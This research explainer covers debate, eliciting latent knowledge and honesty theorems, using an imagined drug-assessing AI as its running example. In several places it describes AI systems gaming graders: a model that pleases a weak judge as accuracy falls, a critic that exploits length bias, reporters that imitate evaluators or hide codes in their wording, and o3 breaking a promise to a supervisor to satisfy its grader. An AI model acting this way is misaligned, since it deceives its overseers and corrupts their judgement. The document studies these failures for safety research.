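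Some honest arguments also fail under this protocol. If all ten subclaims are true and the estimator assigns each a probability of 90 percent, an honest prover can say "too low" every time and gain 0.1. But if an argument needs 1,000 subclaims to be true, the estimator can assign each a probability of 99.9 percent, still insist that the argument fails somewhere, and risk only 0.001. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. For the argument with 1,000 necessary subclaims, ρ is 1,000.

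In their example of a stable argument, 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. For the majority to disappear, 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong. Even if 10 of them, chosen at random, were always wrong, each favourable study would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

Claims about safety are usually less stable than this. To be safe, ScienceAI's drug must not harm the liver, the heart, the user's children or the people who live near the factory, and harm to any one of them makes the conclusion false. ScienceAI could make its argument more stable by giving several overlapping lines of evidence for each organ. If it can't, the protocol rejects the argument even when the drug is safe, which is cautious but would deprive people of a drug that prevents cancer.

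The guaranteed reward for an honest prover also becomes very small. It is 1/ρ for a single round and shrinks by another factor of ρ with each further round. With ρ = 4 and six rounds, it is 1/4,096 of the largest possible reward in the last round, and training would have to learn from a signal that weak. The first version of the paper also defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

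### Experiments with human judges

The best-known early experiment tested a much simpler method than debate. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people chatted with an unreliable model while answering hard exam questions and questions about stories they had too little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

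Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the results on the exam questions. People who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than people who answered wrongly, and those who sent none did best. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows half the answers and the model gets 70 percent of every kind of question right. Together they score 50 + 0.7 × 50 = 85 percent, better than either alone, even if the person never examines the model's arguments. Nobody knows the answer about ScienceAI's drug, so this strategy would mean believing ScienceAI.

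By 2024, researchers were testing debate itself, often by giving debaters a story they could quote to a judge who could not read it. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both human and AI judges in this situation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. The difference suggests that part of the early gains came from debaters showing judges evidence they lacked. Experts are closer to the second situation, because they can read all of ScienceAI's paper but cannot tell what it implies.

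Newer experiments have used judges with strong or mistaken opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones, and none could see the scientific sources that the AI debaters used. Watching two copies of GPT-4o debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 percent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 61 to 60 percent. The adviser did the most damage when it argued against judges who started out right. They kept the right answer in only 49 percent of those sessions.

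Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people, using scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose which of two statements was true, then answered again after either reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or consulting a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent in the debate group and went from 51 to 49 percent in the single-adviser group. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so part of the gain may reflect the debate group's low starting score, and 58 percent accuracy is not much to rely on when deciding about a drug.

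Judges were more accurate when they were confident or when researchers combined their answers. Judges who reported at least 75 percent confidence after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent when groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more, but discussing the debate did not raise it further.

More help does not always make people better judges. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with suggestions got 73 percent of the questions right, compared with 74 percent for those without and 75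 percent for GPT-4 alone.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many had found nothing that contradicted it and took this as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. Toxicologists who know that ScienceAI is usually right could easily take a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation too, especially if they read its paper before hearing from a critic.

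This experiment also shows a weakness in the debate studies, which mostly compare debate with an adviser that is wrong half the time. People who always followed such an adviser would be right only half the time, which is easy to beat. A real system chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a leading model. If ScienceAI were right 95 percent of the time, judges who were right 70 percent of the time would reduce accuracy by overruling it whenever they disagreed. They would do better to run another experiment when ScienceAI lost a debate.

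### Experiments with AI judges

Developers cannot have a person judge every debate during training, so they also need to know whether weaker AI models can act as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests this against the harder baseline. A strong model chose and defended its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it lacked only the skill to solve it reliably.

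Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two pairings it made no real difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the judge did its own checking in at least 67 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in no more than 31 percent with one, because it had started to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a committee will gain little from objections to ScienceAI's drug if it notes them without checking them. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing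 measurable.

Among Carro and colleagues' AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate is too demanding for weak judges, and instead has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.

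The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using only the approval of a weaker AI judge. They used the correct answers only to measure its accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to please the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to play a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers. It matters more that accuracy did not collapse after the peak, because developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

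The critic could learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Such a critic would make even safe drugs look dangerous. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its objections to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, the critic would probably exploit the judge by default.

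### Can small judgements add up to a large one?

None of these experiments answers Carlsmith's doubt that crowd workers could assess new string theory, however small the pieces. Carro and colleagues' judges decided factual questions about unfamiliar subjects, which did not require long chains of reasoning. A dispute about string theory might narrow to whether a certain approximation is legitimate, and judging that can take years of training. At Leike's talk, an audience member described getting physicists to argue with each other about quantum gravity to cope with claims that he or she did not really understand. But that person regularly talked to physicists, so the example does not show that an untrained crowd worker could do the same.

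Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem for research on AI safety. After an argument is divided into pieces, some pieces will still be judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. In the case of ScienceAI's drug, the dispute might narrow to how much two years of data from mice reveal about thirty years in humans. They respond that decomposition is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in safety research.

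Even if each piece is easier to judge, people may still make a mistake when there are many pieces. If they judge each piece correctly 99.9 percent of the time and the conclusion depends on 1,000 pieces, the chance that they judge them all correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Debate avoids this problem because the judge rules on only one piece, but a mistake about that piece then decides the whole debate.

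People also have to combine the answers. Debate treats an argument as a deduction, in which the conclusion is true if all the subclaims are, so Bowkis and colleagues think it handles interdependent evidence badly. Suppose ten subclaims must all be true for ScienceAI's drug to be safe, and each has a 95 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the drug has a 60 percent chance of being safe. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is 95 percent, and if no two can be false at once, it is 50 percent. People could judge every subclaim perfectly and still not know which figure to use.

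Prover-estimator debate partly solves this, because the estimator has to specify how the subclaims depend on one another. But the bound on the computing power it needs grows about eightfold with every subclaim added to a round. The method is therefore practical for only a few subclaims at a time, while a safety assessment may rest on hundreds of interdependent studies.

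## Why might a system trained to answer questions tell people what they already believe?

When experts cannot split the question about ScienceAI's drug into pieces they can judge, they could ask ScienceAI whether the drug kills people. Its developers could train it for this by asking questions that toxicologists can already answer, rewarding correct answers, and hoping that it keeps answering correctly when nobody knows the answer. But ScienceAI could get every training question right, and receive the same reward, either by reporting what it has worked out or by reporting what toxicologists would think.

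*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem under that name and explained why it is hard to solve. The report was published by the Alignment Research Center, a research group Christiano founded.

### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its camera and its many sensors and moving parts because the owners don't know how. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches many sequences of actions for one whose predicted footage they would approve.

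Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owners judge them by the footage alone. If one sequence keeps the diamond safe and another lets a thief swap it for a convincing fake, the footage looks the same, and the search does not favor the safe one. More cameras would make cheating harder, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable enough system could find plans that fool all of them.

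But the predictor must have accounted for the swap to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the thief left. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra output that uses what the predictor has computed to answer questions in plain language. If the owners ask whether the diamond is still in the room and the reporter answers "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

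ScienceAI's paper is like the footage. Experts see the paper but not what ScienceAI worked out while writing it, and a paper about a lethal drug could look just like a paper about a safe one.

To train the reporter, the owners need questions with known answers. They could get these by letting a weak AI system run the vault, because anyone could spot its clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. The reporter would learn to answer correctly about these simple cases, and the owners would hope that it also answered honestly about the complicated ones.

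### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal model of the world into human terms. For instance, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's model and checks which description fits. The human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

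Here is how the two would answer questions about poisons if ScienceAI had worked out that its drug is lethal and toxicologists thought it was probably safe:

| Would this kill the person who swallows it? | Toxicologists' view | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gram of potassium cyanide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A glass of water | No | No | No |
| ScienceAI's drug | Probably not | Yes | No |

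Developers can use cyanide and water as training questions because they know the answers, but they can't use the drug. Both reporters therefore score perfectly in training, and their answers differ only on the drug, which is the question developers need answered.

The human simulator may even score higher in training than the direct translator. If toxicologists give wrong answers to 5 of 10,000 training questions, the direct translator scores 99.95 percent, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100 percent. The human simulator may also be easy to build, because a system that has learned to predict the world has probably learned a good deal about what people believe, and the reporter could reuse that knowledge.

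Training could well produce the direct translator instead. The predictor already has to understand the situation, so Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate that understanding into words. But they wanted a training method that would work however the predictor worked internally. Methods that depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might stop working soon after the systems reach human level, leaving little time to find new ones.

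They looked for such a method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that training would produce the human simulator. One plausible situation is enough to defeat a proposal, even if it is unlikely. To keep the situations simple, they usually assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what and probabilities show how strongly.

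### Better training data

Human simulators do well in training because the answers come from people who see only what the simulator sees. So the builder might get the training answers from someone who knows more. A person could operate the vault, try to fool people watching the footage, and then report what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that imitated the observer would get the answer wrong.

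The breaker replies that training might produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would answer every training question correctly but miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. In the drug example, developers could ask chemists to design poisons that other chemists mistake for medicines. ScienceAI might then learn to answer like an extremely careful chemist, who would still miss a harm that chemistry has not discovered.

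*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, to train an honest persona that reports the information the model has. Instructions bias some of the model's answers. The AI system that helps create the training data has access to these instructions, so the data contain information that a reviewer who read only the answers would lack. This makes it harder for the persona to succeed by imitating such a reviewer. In principle, the persona could still learn to imitate a reviewer who is good at guessing the instructions.

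The builder could next give people AI assistants, trained with methods such as debate, to help them discover what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues argue that even perfectly honest assistants might not be enough, because training a system to make predictions may cost much less than training one to explain them. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train. ScienceAI could then have learned things that toxicologists would not discover even with all the assistance they could afford, and the reporter could give the answers those assisted toxicologists would give.

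A more speculative proposal, called imitative generalisation, is to search for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would then use the improved model to answer the training questions. But the best model for predicting the footage might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. They came to think that this mismatch might cause much of the difficulty, though they were unsure how much.

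### Penalties for the human simulator

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers could try to tell them apart by how they work. They would add a penalty to the training score for some feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks.

One candidate is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. Suppose that a model of toxicologists' reasoning takes 10 million parameters. The dictionary for a small version of ScienceAI might take 1 million, so the penalty would favour the direct translator. The dictionary for a much larger version that used thousands of unfamiliar concepts might take 100 million, so the penalty would favour the human simulator in the systems whose knowledge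 people most need.

A penalty on computing time could favor the direct translator, because it can look up results that the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason from the evidence to a conclusion each time. The breaker replies that a single lookup could be slow if the predictor had trillions of variables, and that imitating people could be quick if the training questions were easy. This counterexample depends on the questions, and developers might find a set hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach much more hopeful than their earlier proposals.

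They also considered penalising reporters that wait for the predictor's final results. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has determined that the thief takes the diamond. The penalty fails if the predictor determines what people will believe before it determines what is true. For example, a thief might first rig the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and only then decide whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people will think the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides, so a reporter can answer "safe" without waiting for that decision to be predicted. Likewise, before ScienceAI determines whether the drug causes a certain harm, it might determine that no trial could detect that harm.

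Another difference is that a human simulator would work with almost any predictor because it needs only the footage, whereas a direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor and would be useless with a different one. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could check whether it was attached to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if it wasn't. This check would be easy to add if the predictor were simple to describe.

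Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across many cases. If two nearly identical plans both involve tampering but people can see it in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. The breaker replies that training would then favour a reporter that tells consistent stories, which could still be false. Christiano and colleagues did not find this reply conclusive, because keeping many false stories consistent might take more computing than telling the truth.

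### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to submit proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem if the judges thought it overcame the counterexamples listed so far. The organisers found new counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

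One popular proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary, but a human simulator can earn that reward too. Suppose ScienceAI could write two equally convincing papers, one about a safe drug and one about a lethal drug. A direct translator would give different answers about the two drugs, while a human simulator would normally give the same answer. But the human simulator could vary its answers by using ScienceAI's internal state as a source of randomness. If toxicologists gave drugs of this type a 10 percent chance of damaging the liver, it could use some irrelevant feature of that state to pick one drug in ten and call it dangerous, whether or not it was. Proposals of this kind got at most an honourable mention.

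Many prizewinners suggested rewarding answers that another AI system could use, for example to work out the predictor's internal state, since random answers would be of little use for this. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its wording, so that "the drug is safe" and "the drug appears to be safe" convey different information to the other system. Restricting the reporter to "yes" and "no" would remove that code, but the reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. These proposals won prizes because the judges could defeat them only by adding the pessimistic assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently while keeping its story consistent.

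Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that reporters should not change their answers abruptly. Suppose a robber steals a diamond ten times, each time putting a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up the first time, half a second the next, and so on, until the tenth time it goes up between two frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth thefts in almost the same way. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then says the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise this jump if they could tell which situations were nearly the same, but the predictor's internal state may not reveal that. If it stores facts as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while barely changing the state.

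Others proposed training reporters for a series of gradually more capable predictors. For the simplest predictor, direct translation might be the easiest way to answer questions. Each new reporter would then need only a small change, and keeping it honest might be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, but replies that a new predictor might adopt a fundamentally different way of thinking alongside the old one. A direct translator would then have to learn to translate both, and imitating people could be easier. The reporter might be honest about facts that ScienceAI represented in the old way and repeat toxicologists' opinions about the rest. Researchers could test by experiment whether AI systems develop like this.

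Some contestants wanted to train on answers from increasingly good evaluators and hope that the reporter would extrapolate to perfect ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) develops a recent version of this idea. Developers tell a language model during training how good the oversight is in each case, then in use ask for behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. They might train ScienceAI on answers labelled as coming from a student, a doctor and a toxicologist with a year to study the question, then ask for the answer a perfect evaluator would accept. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may simply learn how each kind of evaluator answers. Such a model could behave badly when asked for a perfect evaluator's answer, because no perfect evaluator supplied training data for it to imitate.

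These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would. In 2021, Christiano gave roughly even odds that a solution for the worst case exists. Someone who needs only a method that usually works could reasonably combine several of these proposals.

### A formal definition of honesty

The builder can always propose another method, and showing that forty methods fail doesn't show that the next one will. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a June 2026 paper by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, therefore examines what can be proved about all training methods of a certain kind.

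The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets that include an agent's choices and a reward that training increases, as well as facts about the world. An arrow into a choice comes from something the agent can see when it chooses. A variable is latent for a person or system that cannot see it directly, though they may be able to infer it.

In one example, developers train an agent to say whether a computer program is correct. A human engineer also judges the program, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches the engineer's judgement and 0 otherwise. The important arrows are

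program's correctness → engineer's judgement → reward ← agent's answer.

A program's correctness affects the reward only through the engineer's judgement. This makes no difference for simple programs, because the engineer can see whether they are correct. But when a program contains a subtle bug, the engineer cannot see whether it is correct, so the judgement depends on how the program looks.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the real causes at work in the world from the agent's own model of them. An answer is truthful if it is true. When someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

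P(Y = y | what the agent sees) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent sees),

where P is the probability in the agent's own model. In other words, the agent gives its best guess.

Under this definition, if ScienceAI assigned a 40 percent probability to the drug killing the person who takes it, its honest answer to "Would it kill the recipient?" would be "no". People deciding about a drug should therefore ask for the probability. Friedl and colleagues chose the definition partly because language models usually give factual statements instead of lists of probabilities, and they note that a question about probabilities would need a different definition.

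The problem also differs from the one that peer prediction addresses. In peer prediction, a scoring rule rewards advisers for honesty when they answer. ScienceAI's developers want training to make it honest afterward, when people ask about the drug and its answers earn no reward.

### When an honest answer is true

Under Theorem 4.1, honesty and truthfulness coincide if what the agent sees is enough to settle the question and the agent is sufficiently capable. Its best guess is then always true, so it is truthful whenever it is honest.

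The argument starts from an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best action however the environment changes, and they proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, such an agent must have learned how causes and effects are connected. Suppose an agent reports the weather, and the wind gauge jams at "no wind". An agent that merely copied the reading would now do badly. To keep doing well, an agent has to know that the reading depends on both the wind and the state of the gauge.

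If the agent's observations settle the question, a perfect model of the world gives the true answer a probability of 1. The closer the agent comes to perfect performance, the closer its model comes to the perfect one. Once its probabilities are off by less than one half, it gives the true answer a probability above one half, so the true answer is its best guess.

The theorem is encouraging for developers because they can reward true answers even though they can't see what an agent believes. When the agent doesn't know the answer, rewarding truth still encourages it to give the one it thinks most likely. Similarly, if perfect video review will later check a football referee's calls, he does best by calling what he thinks most likely, even if he is sometimes wrong.

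ScienceAI may not meet the theorem's conditions. Nobody has yet taken its drug for thirty years, and the existing data may not be enough to predict the effects of doing so. In that case, ScienceAI's honest answer could be false, however capable it was.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

When developers don't know the true answer, they can only reward a system for agreeing with an evaluator, and evaluators make mistakes. A system can therefore earn reward by reporting what its evaluator would believe, even when that belief is false. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator, a term that covers both human and machine evaluators. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is human.

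According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it is an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that a program has a bug, but 90 percent sure that the engineer will overlook it and approve the program. Answering "incorrect" earns an average reward of 0.1, and answering "correct" earns 0.9. An agent that always chooses the answer with the highest average reward will say "correct", even though it believes the program has a bug.

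Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If the engineer clicked the wrong button 5 percent of the time, for no reason the agent could detect, an honest answer about a bug would still earn 0.95 on average and a dishonest one 0.05. A false theory that all toxicologists learned at university is therefore a greater risk for developers than occasional mistakes by tired toxicologists.

The word "every" makes the result sound stronger than it is in practice, because an agent counts as robustly capable only if it gets the highest possible reward. An agent that answered honestly and lost 5 marks in 10,000 would not qualify, though most people would consider it very capable. The theorem shows which agent gets the most reward, but real training may stop before it finds that agent.

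Christiano and colleagues considered ways to reduce the damage from wrong training answers. Developers could penalise an answer only when people were confident that another was better, and have an AI critic point out reasons for doubt. They could also look for the few examples that influenced the reporter unusually strongly, then check or discard them. If training even slightly favoured the direct translator, it could tolerate some wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore worried more about what would happen if the training answers were perfect.

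### When training feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares an agent that aims to say what is most likely to be true with one that aims to say what the evaluator would say. The evaluator is right throughout training, so both agents give the same answers and get the same reward. They give different answers in at least one situation outside training, where the evaluator is wrong. A method that could produce any agent with a perfect training score could therefore produce the one that aims to match the evaluator.

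Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it happens in simple systems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption of indifference. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no training strategy can guarantee honesty if its feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour. But such feedback doesn't by itself make training indifferent between two agents that give the same answers. Although both get the same reward, the network's design, its starting point and the order of the training examples may still make one of them far more likely to emerge.

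### Is training indifferent?

Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem would therefore no longer apply if developers learned enough about their method to rule out that it produces the evaluation simulator, even if they didn't change the method.

Some evidence suggests that they could learn a good deal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents were then trained on a different target. Afterwards, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, where its training hadn't determined which one it should choose, and recorded which one it went to across 276 different pairings.

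Brown and Young analysed 108 agents. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. In about 90 percent of cases, the higher-scoring object was the one the agent chose more often. Shape usually affected choices more than colour did. Agents also kept some preference for the first target after training on the second, and reversing the order of the two stages sometimes significantly changed what they preferred. A model with few parameters could predict an agent's preferences from its training history.

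So training can favour one goal over another even when both earn full reward. If early goals also persist in language models, training for honesty before training for approval might help. But this is speculative, because the agents only chose between shapes in a maze, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold when a model chooses between reporting the truth and imitating an evaluator.

Training could also favour the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, and *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when this produces systems that think about how to get rewards. In the model, more varied training makes such reasoning more likely, and with enough variety it comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start. A plausible explanation is that a habit suited to one task is reinforced only on that task, whereas asking "What would the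 grader like?" helps on all of them. A human simulator's strategy is similarly general, since it works for questions about drugs, programs and diamonds. Experiments on real models give this worry some support. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

### Could developers reward what the system believes?

The theorems apply to rewards that depend on things developers can observe, such as the agent's answers and the evaluator's judgements. If developers could read ScienceAI's beliefs from the numbers inside its network, they could reward it for reporting those beliefs, even when no toxicologist knew the answer. In the diagram, an arrow would run from the agent's belief to the reward. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback, and Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that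 information beyond a reporter's behaviour seemed necessary.

Developers would still have to find the belief. They could search the network for a signal that is on when a statement is true, using statements whose truth they know. But another signal might be on when people believe a statement. The two signals would match on every statement in the search, just as the two reporters agree on every training question, but they would differ on the drug. Looking inside the network therefore helps only if the signals differ in some other way that developers can recognise. Training ScienceAI on such a signal might also teach it to produce the signal without the belief.

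### Do people and machines share concepts?

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. But ScienceAI might not represent "liver failure" as a single variable, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer about liver failure would be. The proofs also cover only questions about the value of a variable, such as whether the drug damages the liver, not questions about causes, such as why it prevents cancer.

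Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept is sure to have a translation into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things they can observe. Each explains the connection between the observations with concepts of their own. Alice's concept is guaranteed to be something that could be calculated from Bob's concepts, whatever those are, if and only if it has two properties:

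- Once someone knows the concept's value, one observation gives no further information about the other.
- Either observation alone is enough to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas is one example. When a container of gas has settled to an even temperature, measuring any part of it reveals that temperature. Once the temperature is known, measuring one part provides no further information about a distant part. Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature. For his concepts to explain why two distant parts resemble each other, they must contain the information the parts share, which includes the temperature, so Alice can translate her concept of temperature into his concepts.

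The properties are also necessary, because Bob might use either observation as his concept. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she could work out her concept from each observation alone.

Real concepts will usually satisfy these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that a correspondingly approximate translation still exists. "Liver failure" may nearly satisfy them, since a blood test and a physical examination can each reveal it. A subtle harm that would show up only once, thirty years later, may be far from satisfying them. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to predict the two observations equally well, so it applies only to measurements that toxicologists can predict as well as ScienceAI can. Even if a translation exists, training may not find it. In the SmartVault example, the direct translator also exists, but the difficulty is getting training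 to produce it instead of the human simulator.

### How likely is the wrong reporter?

Theorem 5.2 establishes that training may produce an evaluation simulator, and gives no probability. That probability largely determines how much ScienceAI's answer is worth. Suppose that toxicologists put the chance that the drug is lethal at 10 percent, so their best guess is that it is not, and that ScienceAI has worked out the truth. A direct translator would answer "no" only if the drug was not lethal, while a human simulator would answer "no" in any case. If q is the chance that training produced the direct translator, then after a "no" the chance that the drug is lethal is

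0.1 × (1 − q) / (0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9).

The answer lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 9 percent if q is 10 percent, to about 5 percent if q is 50 percent, and to about 0.1 percent if q is 99 percent. But under these assumptions, a single "yes" would settle the matter even if q were only 10 percent, because a human simulator would never call the drug lethal while toxicologists thought it was probably safe.

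## How well do current methods get models to say what they know?

Researchers have begun to test on real models whether training makes them serve the people who use them or the process that scores them.

### What reinforcement learning did to o3

Højmark and colleagues examined OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at four stages of a training run that rewarded it for completing tasks and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model followed the wishes of users and developers or did whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. The model's behaviour normally doesn't show which, because graders mostly reward what developers want.

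The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They made two copies and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each used the marks that the grader preferred in its own documents, the model was following the grader. The two preferences had to conflict, because a model that read only about the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

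Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of the models, but the one trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader.

During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, while its preferences between other parties changed much less. The clearest example is a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the job only by using it. Late in training, a copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

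The late model already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behavior after reading them showed that it would mostly keep its promise if it thought the grader wanted that. A developer who saw only the 9 percent figure might have concluded that the model was honest.

The evidence is limited because the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of programming tasks, and because companies give models safety training before releasing them. A model that follows its grader is also not necessarily a human simulator, since it could break promises to please the grader and still answer factual questions correctly. But ScienceAI's answers about its drug would be of little use if they depended on what it thought toxicologists would reward.

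A model may think about its grader without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Several methods for finding latent knowledge look for such signs.

### Reading a truth signal inside the network

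When a language model reads a text, each layer of its network represents every word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers can use statements they know to be true or false to choose weights that give true statements high scores. They then apply the probe to statements they cannot check.

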